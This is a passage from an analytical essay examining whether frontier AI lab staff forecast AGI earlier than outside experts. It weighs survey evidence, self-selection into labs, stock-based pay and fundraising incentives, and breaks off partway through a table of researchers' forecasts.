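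The participants considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI's capabilities by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario to be the best match for what had happened. The averages were:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"AI experts" (industry and policy staff)** | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
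| **Economists** | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| **Superforecasters** | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| **General public** | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The AI experts were barely more optimistic than the economists, and the public thought rapid progress more likely than either group did. Opinions varied far more within each group than between groups. The middle half of AI experts put the probability of the slow scenario anywhere from about 17% to 60%, so knowing someone's group would have helped little in guessing their forecast.

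These results are weaker evidence about lab staff than LEAP's, though. Karger and colleagues recruited from heavily funded AI start-ups as well as from the developers of leading models, so some of the 27 industry staff may not have worked at frontier labs. They also merged the 27 with the 25 policy staff in most of the analysis. They did this to make the results easier to present, and larger groups usually give more reliable averages, but merging also hides a difference that exists in only one of the original groups.

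Under the formula used for LEAP, a direct comparison of 27 industry staff with 69 economists would reliably detect a gap as small as about 0.64 standard deviations. If only the industry staff differ from the economists, the comparison that merges industry and policy staff would reliably detect that gap only if it were at least about 1.0 standard deviations.

In their written explanations, industry staff mentioned diminishing returns from AI more often than economists or policy staff did when discussing productivity growth. This doesn't fit the stereotype of the AI enthusiast well, although it may reflect only a handful of people.

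LEAP's panellists answered a shortened version of the survey in February 2026, and this time there was a possible gap between groups. The median forecast for the rapid scenario was 23% among industry and policy staff, 20% among economists and 15% among computer scientists. If industry staff raised their group's median, they thought the rapid scenario more likely than computer scientists did, who are the outsiders most like them. But the merged group may have contained more policy staff than industry staff, as the original panel did, and some of those policy researchers worked at organisations that focus on advanced AI, such as Epoch AI and the Future of Life Institute. The forecasts also overlapped heavily, with the middle half running from 12% to 30% among industry and policy staff and from 10% to 25% among computer scientists.

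Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they expected AI to improve at different speeds. Anthropic's survey suggested the opposite about its staff and the public. Both could be true if the people who expect the fastest progress are concentrated in frontier labs, because a survey with few of them would find little disagreement about speed.

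### Earlier surveys of researchers

Murphy and colleagues point out that before LEAP, most surveys of AI experts sampled researchers who had published at leading conferences. In one that Karger and colleagues cite, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for forecasts, and the median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047. This is a useful record of opinion in the field, but university and company researchers both publish at these conferences, and the overall median could be the same whether the two groups agreed or differed by ten years.

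In a survey published in 2018, researchers with less time in the field and fewer citations tended to give earlier dates for human-level AI, according to Murphy and colleagues. If lab researchers are younger on average than professors, they might give earlier dates even if their employer had no influence on them. A fair comparison would therefore compare a lab researcher four years out of a doctorate with a university researcher at the same stage.

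Some surveys have also questioned the same people more than once. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues matched some of their respondents to their answers in the 2018 study. Researchers could use such data to follow people who moved from a university to a lab, if they also had records of where each person worked at the time of each survey.

### The comparison that is still missing

For now, the best reason to suspect a gap comes from comparing LEAP with Anthropic's survey. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, while the median LEAP expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. These questions are very different, since Anthropic's is about people's own jobs and LEAP's is about every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, most people who expected AI to be able to do that much of their work by 2030 would probably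 put AGI well before 2050. A real gap between lab staff and outside experts therefore seems more likely than not, but its size is unknown.

To find out whether lab staff expect AGI sooner, someone would have to ask researchers at frontier labs and comparable outsiders the same question in the same month. The outsiders should match the lab researchers in field, career stage and publication record, and everyone should give their own probability that AGI, under one definition, will exist by each of several years. It would also help to ask about AI's role in speeding up AI research, where lab staff have the most relevant experience. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes LEAP's fourth round, which covered this subject and has questions that could be reused.

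The study could be fairly small. By the same formula, 63 people in each group would be enough to detect a gap of half a standard deviation, and at Anthropic alone, 1,334 employees answered the company's survey. It would probably be harder to get several competing labs to let an outside team question their researchers, and to convince those researchers that their employers would never see their answers.

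## Did people who already expected AGI soon choose to work at the labs?

Sorting alone can produce a large gap in AGI expectations between lab staff and other researchers, even if nobody at a lab learns anything special or changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 equally able researchers, 200 expect AGI by 2030 (the believers) and 800 don't (the sceptics). Half of the believers would take a job at a frontier lab, because they think they would do the most important work of their lives there. Only a tenth of the sceptics would, because they see a lab as just another software company.

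The labs end up with 100 believers and 80 sceptics, so 56% of their staff expect AGI by 2030. The 820 researchers who work elsewhere also include 100 believers, but that is only 12% of them. A survey would show this gap even though the whole group still contains the same 200 believers as before.

The result depends on how much more willing believers are to join:

*believers per sceptic at the labs = believers per sceptic overall × (believers' joining rate ÷ sceptics' joining rate)*

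Here that is 0.25 × 5, or 1.25 believers for every sceptic. If high salaries led a third of the sceptics to join instead of a tenth, believers would make up only 27% of staff. Sorting by belief may therefore have weakened as the labs grew into large, well-paying employers. If so, the first people to join should have differed more from their peers in their expectations about AGI before joining than recent recruits did.

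These numbers are invented, but a starting share of 20% is plausible. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a sceptic's forum post, cites a survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. The other 24% thought it likely or had no firm view.

### Applying, hiring and leaving

A five-to-one difference in joining rates could come from three modest differences. If believers are 1.7 times as likely as sceptics to apply, 1.7 times as likely to get an offer if they apply, and 1.7 times as likely to stay if they join, they are 4.9 times as likely to be on the staff.

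People who expect AGI soon have obvious reasons to apply to a lab. They may want to help build it or get rich from it, or, if they dread it, to make it safer. Self-selection therefore draws in worried people as well as enthusiasts.

It is less obvious why a lab would hire for shared belief, because it might be expected to want the most able people whether or not they expect AGI by 2030. The economist Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, modelled how people in a firm come to share beliefs, often without anyone intending it. The model assumes that people can disagree even when they have the same information, and that employees make decisions their managers care about.

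Suppose a manager is hiring a researcher who will decide whether to spend a computing budget on a bigger model or a new design, and she is 90% sure that the bigger model is right. She would give a candidate who agrees with her a 90% chance of choosing well, and one who disagrees a 10% chance. The second candidate would have to be far more talented to make up for that. If she were only 60% sure, the chances would be 60% and 40%, and a difference in talent could easily outweigh the disagreement. Candidates reason the same way about managers, and prefer a firm whose approach they think is right. People who work together also learn from the same experiences, which brings their beliefs closer still, but that is an effect of culture rather than selection.

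The model predicts that shared beliefs will be strongest where managers have strong views and employees make important decisions, and stronger among important employees than among the rest. These beliefs should also survive staff turnover, because the firm selects each new group of recruits in the same way. Van den Steen adds that success may produce a strong culture instead of the other way round. A successful lab whose staff all believe in scaling is therefore weaker evidence for that belief than it looks.

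The model's assumptions fit the labs fairly well. Researchers there spend heavily on uncertain ideas, and many founders had firm views about AGI from the start. The model also implies more agreement among senior researchers than among, say, sales staff. Anthropic's staff gave divided answers about whether AI could soon do most of their own work, but the survey combined all departments, so researchers could agree with each other much more than staff overall.

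There is little direct evidence that labs favor job candidates who expect AGI soon. The journalist Karen Hao reported that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to its charter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). This rewards commitment to building AGI safely, which employees can have without expecting AGI by a particular year. But someone who thinks AGI is a century away would probably struggle to show much enthusiasm for that mission.

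Departures can change the average view at a company even if nobody changes their mind. If half of the 80 sceptics in the example left and nobody replaced them, believers would rise from 56% of staff to 71%. In surveys taken before and after, it would look as if people had been convinced. When staff leave because they are alarmed by how near AGI seems, the average moves the other way.

### Pay in shares as a filter

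Suppose a lab can offer a researcher either $300,000 in cash, or $200,000 in cash plus shares with a market value of $100,000. Another company offers $280,000 in cash. If the lab pays only cash, believers and sceptics both have reason to accept. If it pays partly in shares, a believer who thinks the shares are worth three times their price values the offer at $500,000, while a sceptic who thinks they are worth half their price values it at $250,000 and goes elsewhere. Both offers cost the lab the same, but the second attracts only the believer, who would still have reason to accept it with a somewhat lower salary.

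A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so it is worth most to someone who expects the price to rise. Firms may therefore grant options to attract employees who are optimistic about the company. *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?* (Oyer and Schaefer, 2004) tested this explanation against two others, that options motivate staff to work harder and that they stop staff leaving.

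Oyer and Schaefer rejected motivation as an explanation for employee stock options. One middle manager's effort hardly affects a company's share price, so options make the manager's pay much riskier while encouraging very little extra effort. Attracting optimists and retaining staff both fitted the data. Using option packages from a survey in 2000, they calculated that a somewhat risk-averse employee who expected the share price to rise by about 25% a year would prefer the options to a cash salary that cost the employer the same. That expectation is optimistic, but modest for someone who thinks their employer is about to build AGI.

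Companies that gave options to ordinary staff also tended to be smaller and to have more volatile share prices than others, and only 62% of them had positive cash flow, compared with 93% of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic have had much in common with these companies. Oyer and Schaefer argue that a shortage of cash is a good reason to use options only if employees are more optimistic than professional investors. Otherwise employees are an expensive source of money, because they dislike risk and know less about finance than those investors do. Explaining the options by a shortage of cash therefore also depends on optimistic people sorting into these firms.

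An optimist can usually buy a company's shares through a broker without working there, so a firm can't easily pay lower wages in return for shares. *Employee Sentiment and Stock Option Compensation* (Bergman and Jenter, 2007) examined this weakness in the argument. Bergman and Jenter argued that firms gain from paying in options only if staff value options more than publicly traded shares, or if those shares are overpriced. They also found that firms used options more when employees were likely to be overoptimistic. The objection applies less to a lab that hasn't listed its shares, because working there may be the only way for an ordinary researcher to own any.

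Still, the filter selects for faith in a company, which is only loosely related to when someone expects AGI. A researcher might expect AGI in 2029 but think that a rival will build it, or that governments will take most of the profits. Another might expect AGI in 2060 but want a lab's shares because it sells good software. The filter should be even weaker at Google DeepMind, since the value of Google's shares also depends on advertising and other businesses.

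Shares can also affect employees' beliefs after they join. Cowgill and Zitzewitz, in *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, found that on days when a company's share price rose, its employees' beliefs about its performance became more optimistically biased. The effect lasted only a day or two, so it is unlikely to explain why people's AGI forecasts differ by years. This doesn't settle whether shares give staff a lasting motive to talk up progress.

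### Earlier dates among AGI researchers

Before the frontier labs were large, their nearest equivalent was AGI research, a small field whose members wanted to build general AI while most AI researchers worked on narrower problems. People in this field gave earlier dates for AGI than other AI researchers did, as we would expect if people who already thought AGI was near chose to work on it.

The main evidence comes from a collection of public predictions assembled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* divides the forecasters by field and gives the median year by which each group thought human-level AI more likely than not. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, including attendees of two AGI conferences. It asked for the year by which there was a 50% chance of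 AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) later put the same question to authors at mainstream conferences.

| Source | Group | Number | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Impacts** (statements since 2000) | AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| | Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
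| | Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| | Others | 6 | 2101 |
| **Müller and Bostrom** (2012–13) | AGI conference participants | 72 | 2040 |
| | Most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 |
| | Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 |
| | Philosophy of AI conference | 43 | 2048 |
| **Walsh** (2017) | AI conference authors | 200 | 2061 |
| | Robotics experts | 101 | 2065 |
| | Readers of a news article about AI | About 500 | 2039 |

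In the first dataset, AGI researchers' median date is 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) reports that about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. If sorting explained all of this, people with earlier-than-median dates would have been nearly six times (85/15) as likely to enter the field as people with later ones, which is close to the five-to-one ratio in the example. But there were only 13 AGI researchers, so 85% is 11 people, and if two of them had given later-than-median dates, the ratio would have fallen to about two. The ratio also depends on a classification of the forecasters that a colleague of Grace's made quickly and, by Grace's account, imprecisely.

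Grace tried to tell the possible causes apart by comparing how each group's predicted dates were distributed. Selection should make the AGI researchers resemble the most optimistic part of the wider field. If they were underestimating the difficulty of their own project, as people often do, all their waiting times should be shorter by a similar proportion. Expertise might show up as dates that nobody well informed would give, or as a narrower range. She found that all of these would produce similar curves, and each roughly fitted the data. AI Impacts treated the gap of about two decades as a rough upper limit on the selection bias, since other biases could also have contributed to it.

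Expertise may not fully explain the early dates either. Grace pointed out that if early dates came from being close to the work, mainstream AI researchers' dates should fall between those of AGI researchers and the public. They do in the first dataset, but its "others" group has only six people. In Walsh's survey, members of the public gave dates more than two decades earlier than the AI researchers, and almost the same as those of Müller and Bostrom's AGI group. These respondents had chosen to answer a survey attached to an article about AI beating top poker players, so they were hardly typical. Even so, people evidently don't need much technical knowledge to give an early date.

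Müller and Bostrom's survey also shows a smaller gap on other measures. The AGI group's median year for a 50% chance was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors, but the medians for a 90% chance were only five years apart (2065 and 2070). The average years for a 50% chance were nearly the same, at 2073 and 2072, because a few people in each group gave very late dates. About 65% of the AGI group responded, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI meetings, so many of the AGI group knew them. If only the most interested of the cited authors replied, and they expected AI sooner than the rest, the true gap was larger.

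These AGI researchers did not have to work at a frontier lab to be counted, so they provide useful evidence about whether people who expected AGI soon chose the field, but only indirect evidence about whether such people chose a particular company. The best early figure for a company comes from a poll at OpenAI. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) reported that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, and that half the lab bet it was likely within 15 years, or by about 2035. Staff mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond, and their estimates differed widely.

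Around the same time, researchers who had published at leading conferences gave far later dates. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed some of them again in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress*, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2076. The definitions differ, so the gap of four decades is only a rough guide. But it suggests that lab staff already expected AGI much sooner than other researchers did, years before ChatGPT made the labs famous. The vote doesn't show how many staff held those views before joining.

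### What Legg wrote before DeepMind

Answering this question requires dated statements that people made before they had a lab to work for or promote. Shane Legg made an unusually good one in December 2009, when he was a researcher at University College London, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his annual blog post of predictions, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI, 2028 as the average, and a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. His 2011 post gave the same most likely year and average. He wrote in the 2009 post that 2025 had been his prediction for the previous ten years. Al Fin (2009) quoted the dates that same month in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, so Legg can't have added them later.

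His evidence was public. He plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years and expected growth to continue, reaching about 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. More computing power would also make that search easier and let less efficient algorithms work. This was an early argument for relying on growing computing power, but it didn't go as far as the later view that scaling known methods would be nearly enough.

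Legg had little to gain from saying this, since in 2009 predicting an early date for AGI was more likely to harm an academic's career than help it. In the comments below the post, he wrote that most AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank". Other researchers may also have expected AGI early and kept quiet, in which case surveys from those years would overstate the profession's scepticism.

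His date also barely moved after he had a company. His 2009 forecast implies even odds by about 2027, only a year before the more recent date for minimal AGI that The Decoder reported. If his financial interests or his colleagues at DeepMind had made him expect AGI sooner, his date would probably have moved earlier. Minimal AGI may be a lower bar than what he had in mind in 2009, so a small shift in either direction could go unnoticed.

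Legg's case shows that a founder can arrive at an early date for AGI entirely before the job, but it can't show how common this is. People look up his old posts because DeepMind succeeded, and others with similar views never started a lab. Another commenter, Tim Tyler, said his own 2008 estimate matched Legg's to the year. Founders also differ from employees because nobody had to hire them. But if Van den Steen's model is right, a founder's beliefs matter more than any employee's, because they affect who joins later.

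One exchange in the comments is a small example of sorting. The researcher Carl Shulman asked whether people with comparable ability and knowledge would give similar dates. Legg answered that the very few people he knew who followed the same subjects did, but he conceded that there was "quite likely a selection bias here", both in whom he asked and in who bothered to study all those subjects. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and the brain who strongly disagreed. Legg replied that Tenenbaum worked in cognitive science, which he didn't expect to contribute much. Legg may have been right about cognitive science, but if people must know the relevant fields to be qualified to judge, and they enter those fields because they find them promising, the qualified people will tend to agree.

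### Selection for good judgement

The main reply is that selection need not mean bias, because the people who joined the labs early may have been those who had judged scaling correctly. Similarly, an investment firm that hired everyone who had predicted a crash would have unusual staff, but it might also have the best forecasters.

Legg's post gives this reply some support. He wrote that many people had told him that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, had nothing to do with AGI. He disagreed, and reinforcement learning later became central to DeepMind's work and to the training of today's leading models. Al Fin had objected that human intelligence "is not algorithmic", so faster computers would not be enough without new paradigms. That objection looks much weaker now. Legg was right that machines would learn their abilities from large amounts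 of computation, but he was less successful with the details. He expected a group of techniques including deep belief networks, liquid computation and slow feature analysis to play the role of the brain's cortex within ten years, but today's leading models mostly rely on a different design.

Selection does cause bias when people's dates differ partly by luck. Suppose the public evidence points to 2045 and each researcher's estimate misses this by a random amount, early or late, so that the estimates are unbiased overall. If the researchers who happened to guess 2035 go to the labs, the average estimate there will be ten years too early, even though no one reasoned worse than anyone else. AI Impacts makes the same point about noisy forecasters. Some of the variation is probably luck and some is insight, and we can't tell from the early dates alone how much is due to each.

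Even if the believers' expectations come entirely from insight, working at a lab adds nothing to that insight. In the opening example, 100 believers work at labs and another 100 work elsewhere. If the believers judged scaling well, both groups did, so a professor who expects AGI by 2030 deserves as much attention as an OpenAI engineer who does. An outsider should then judge believers by what they got right in the past, regardless of where they work now.

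Sorting also misleads people who hear from one group more than the other. In the example, only 20% of the researchers are believers, but a journalist who found half her interviewees at labs and half elsewhere would find that 34% of them were. AI Impacts saw this as the real source of bias in published forecasts. About 80% of the surveys it had recorded were of AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those were of AGI researchers in particular. Early dates are also more likely to be made public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts this effect at less than a decade for median predictions.

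### Following the same people before and after hiring

A study could measure selection directly by asking a large group of doctoral students in machine learning when they expect AGI, then asking them again every year as they move into jobs. Comparing the first answers of students who later joined labs with those of students who went elsewhere would show how much of the gap existed before anyone started work. If both groups had given the same dates as students, selection into the labs could not explain a gap that appeared later, unless sceptics had left the labs and dropped out of the comparison.

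The study would be much more useful if it also tracked students who didn't join the labs. Students who applied and were rejected were as keen to join as those who were hired, so if the two groups were equally able, a difference in their beliefs would suggest that labs hire people who share their views. Comparing students who accepted offers with those who turned them down would show how far belief affects that choice. The researchers would also have to follow staff who left, and keep asking them the same question.

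Existing surveys cannot show whether people who joined the labs already expected AGI soon. Only 45 of the 740 experts in Grace's 2022 survey had also taken part in the previous round, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. If a tenth of them had moved to a lab in between, that would be four or five people. Zhang and colleagues did follow individuals, and their result shows why such a study needs a comparison group. The combined forecast of the people they recontacted moved from 2062 in the first survey to 2076 in 2019. If a lab employee had kept her forecast at 2062, it would have ended up 14 years earlier than her peers' only because theirs had changed.

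The labs would have some influence even on dates collected before hiring. Students read the labs' papers, do internships there and have friends on the staff, and some may talk themselves into an early date because they want the job. The first round of questions should therefore come early in a doctorate, before most students have decided where to apply.

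## Do money and fundraising make the dates earlier?

Staff at frontier labs gain if others expect AGI soon, whatever they themselves expected when they joined. Money seems to affect how the labs' leaders talk about AGI, especially which milestones they give a year for and to which audience. There is much less evidence that it makes those years earlier. One of the better tests is to look at people who gave up their stake in a lab, and their forecasts have not moved sharply later.

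### Who gains, and how much

Shares in a lab are a claim on its future profits, and investors pay more for profits that arrive sooner. If they discount future money at a rate *r* per year, bringing the same profits forward by *t* years changes their present value like this:

*new value = old value × (1 + r)ᵗ*

If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, profits that come one year sooner are worth 10% more today. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). If half of that value came from profits that depend on AGI (a made-up figure), persuading investors to expect AGI a year earlier would add about $75 billion. One executive's remark rarely persuades every investor, and AGI might bring so much competition that nobody profits much. Still, founders who own billions of dollars in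 shares have a lot to gain from small changes in what investors expect.

Labs also need money for computing power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document that Anthropic had to file before selling shares, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate it would take nearly 12 years to bring in $800 billion. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast. Such growth doesn't require AGI, but an investor who expects AGI by 2030 will find it easier to believe in.

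Anthropic did not urgently need cash. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) highlighted losses of over $80 billion in 2026, but Mowshowitz attributes these to the rise in Anthropic's share price, which increased the non-cash cost of notes that convert into shares. By his figures, the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year.

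OpenAI has had a harder time. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. In September he said that OpenAI wouldn't rush, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* reported that by December OpenAI had moved the offering to the first half of 2027. It had also cut the private round it was raising from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped. Brockman had said that same autumn that AGI had more or less arrived. Investors might have offered even less if he hadn't, but talk of AGI evidently doesn't guarantee that a lab will raise as much as it wants.

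Early dates also help labs recruit staff and argue for the policies they want. A researcher who expects AGI in three years may want to be at a lab when it happens. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027 and asked for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of extra power for AI by 2027. Those requests would have looked far less urgent if it had forecast 2045.

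### What discourages early dates

Leaders who name a year risk being publicly wrong, but so far the penalty has been mild. Musk's first deadline for AI smarter than any single human passed at the end of 2025. In February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX took over xAI, and in June SpaceX completed what Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts as the first giant AI listing. SpaceX also sells launches and satellite internet, so its investors may not have cared much about Musk's AI forecasts. Other leaders avoid the risk by saying that AGI "could" arrive by a certain year, which is almost impossible to disprove.

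A company that says its product will soon outthink everyone also gives governments a reason to regulate it or even take it over. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the company's filing. A lab that mainly wanted governments to leave it alone would do better to give late dates, but one that wanted rules its smaller rivals couldn't afford might prefer early ones.

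Predicting a date for AGI is legally riskier in a prospectus than on a podcast. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over materially false or misleading statements in the registration statement, which includes the prospectus. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, while directors and the executives who sign can avoid liability by showing that they took reasonable care. Congress later gave companies some protection for forecasts, but not for those made in an initial public offering.

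### Anthropic's speeches and its prospectus

Anthropic is a useful case because its leaders had made many public forecasts before it had to write a prospectus. It published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and priced its shares at $83 on 18 November. When the offering closed two days later, Anthropic and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

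In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60% (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, "closing the loop", or getting AI to build its own successors, is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. But the company is more cautious about timing, warning in a passage quoted in Carpenter's *Anthropic's IPO statement* (2026) that it may recognise a significant acceleration only after it has happened.

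Lawyers can't be the whole reason for this caution. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which is not a legal document, dates "closing the loop" only as "20XX?". In the video for investors, Amodei said that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if the company gets it right, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The founders' letter suggests that AI could bring cures for major diseases within reach. Neither remark includes a year. Individuals at Anthropic seem more willing to give dates than the company, though its submission to the White House was an exception.

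The company also sounded calmer about danger than some of its staff. Nolan found its warnings perhaps the wildest of any company going public, since they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the filing played the danger down quite a lot compared with what Anthropic usually says. The State of AI reported that a few weeks before the filing, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade at above 10%. Hubinger must think that AI capable of this could arrive within that time. He probably believes it, since saying so just before the share sale was unlikely to raise the price.

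A vague prospectus is weak evidence that executives doubt their own dates, because a cautious lawyer would cut an AGI forecast whether or not the chief executive believed it. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that an honest opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. If a prospectus forecast AGI by 2028, investors who lost money could look for internal emails that suggested 2035. The claims a company does make are more revealing. Anthropic accepted legal liability for telling investors that self-improving AI is essential to its business, which suggests that its leaders mean it.

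### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI also had a contract under which it could have gained financially by declaring AGI early. When Microsoft invested in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI, and that OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. In December 2024, The Information reported that a later agreement between the companies had defined AGI as systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

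Microsoft had the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Patel in February 2025 that companies claiming to have reached AGI were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", though he may well have thought so regardless of Microsoft's interest.

The two companies then undid the clause in stages. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI came first. In April 2026, they agreed that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until 2030 regardless of its technological progress. By the time of Brockman's remark in September, declaring AGI would no longer have ended those payments, so the contract is a poor explanation for the remark.

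Even at its strongest, the clause rewarded OpenAI for declaring that AGI had arrived, not for predicting that it would arrive soon. Predicting an early date might have hurt OpenAI, since it would have given Microsoft time to renegotiate.

### The critics and their replies

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made one of the best-known arguments about these incentives in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She argued that organisations building AI and organisations warning about it both attract more money and attention when AGI seems close, so neither has much reason to question early dates. She gave the example of Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which attracted large sums, alarmed other governments into funding their own programmes and then disappointed. She also thought researchers who criticised the prevailing optimism met social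 pressure more often than counterarguments.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in the comments that "scam" was the wrong word for honest reasoning with an unconscious bias. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic. But he said most of the people he knew who gave early dates worked at nonprofits and hadn't got their views from companies, so the companies' bias was no reason to change one's mind. He said people who gave early dates also complained that they couldn't speak freely for fear of sounding alarmist. Legg had described much the same fear in 2009.

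Alexander's first point, about nonprofits, doesn't fully answer Taylor, because charities that warn about AI also depend on donors who think the matter is urgent. His second point, that finding a motive for a belief doesn't refute the arguments for it, is stronger. AI has improved much faster since 2019 than most sceptics expected, which suggests that at least some of the people who predicted early dates were responding to something real.

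The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is critical of the industry, focuses more on how companies use the promise of AGI. *Artificial Power* (2025) calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments", because complaints about a machine's electricity use or its maker's market power look petty if the machine will soon cure cancer and solve climate change. Companies could use the promise this way even if AGI really were close, so AI Now's criticism better explains why they talk about AGI than it shows that their dates are wrong.

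Some critics go further and suggest that the labs promote AGI because their current products can't pay for the investment. This is less plausible now, at least for Anthropic, whose revenue grew more than twelvefold in a year. But the company has committed to spend far more than it earns.

Lawfare's criticism of Aschenbrenner is more personal, because his investment fund bet on the forecast in his essay *Situational Awareness*. By 2025 the fund held more than $1.5 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal. He disclosed the fund on the essay's website. An investor who stakes his reputation and savings on a forecast has a reason to get it right, but funds usually charge fees on other people's money, so a manager can profit from a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

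Critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning that it advertises its products by calling them dangerous. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that the charge came up again in June 2026, when Anthropic suggested, days after filing confidentially to go public, that the world might benefit from slowing AI down. Anthropic made its proposal conditional on its rivals agreeing and on some means of enforcement, so it would give up little unless the others accepted. The proposal is therefore consistent with both sincere worry and clever advertising, even though calling for a slowdown seems a strange way to sell shares in an AI company.

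### What proof would look like

The critics show that a motive exists. To show that it changes forecasts, someone would have to compare people who have the motive with similar people who don't, and check whose forecasts were right. Michaely and Womack (1999) made this comparison for stock analysts in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*.

When a company goes public, investment banks called underwriters sell its shares and earn large fees. The same banks employ analysts who tell investors which shares to buy, and a bank that wants more business from a company has a reason to recommend it. Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. Soon after the offerings, analysts at the lead underwriters issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other banks. Over the year after a recommendation,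 shares recommended by the underwriters' analysts did about 18 percentage points worse than shares recommended by the other analysts.

This alone doesn't prove that the fees were to blame, because underwriters might have had worse analysts. Michaely and Womack therefore compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other banks' clients. At 12 of 14 banks, the bank's own clients did worse, so the same research departments were less reliable when their employer had a stake.

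Companies might also have chosen the banks that already thought most highly of them. The analysts' optimism would then have come from selection, as it might at an AI lab. Returns can't show whether an analyst is lying or sincerely overrates a client, so Michaely and Womack asked a small group of investment professionals, most of whom blamed the conflict of interest. This survey is the weakest part of the study because it relies on people's opinions of other people's motives.

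Nobody can yet score AGI forecasts in this way. The closest equivalent is to compare the forecasts a person makes while holding a stake in a lab with those the same person makes without one, much as one might compare a bank's recommendations about its clients with its other recommendations.

### People whose stake changed

Five well-known researchers have left OpenAI or Google since 2023 and given dates afterwards:

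| Person | Forecast at the lab | Forecast after leaving | New stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Daniel Kokotajlo** (left OpenAI, April 2024) | About 2027 (November 2023) | 2028 (April 2025); about 2030 (November 2025) | A nonprofit known for its forecasts |
| **Leopold Aschenbrenner** (left OpenAI, April 2024) | No comparable date | 2027 "strikingly plausible" (June 2024) | An investment fund |
| **Geoffrey Hinton** (left Google, May 2023) | 20 years or less (March 2023) | 5 to 20 years (May 2023) | Mainly his reputation |
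| **Andrej Karpathy** (left OpenAI, February 2024) | No comparable date | About ten years (October 2025) | An education start-up |
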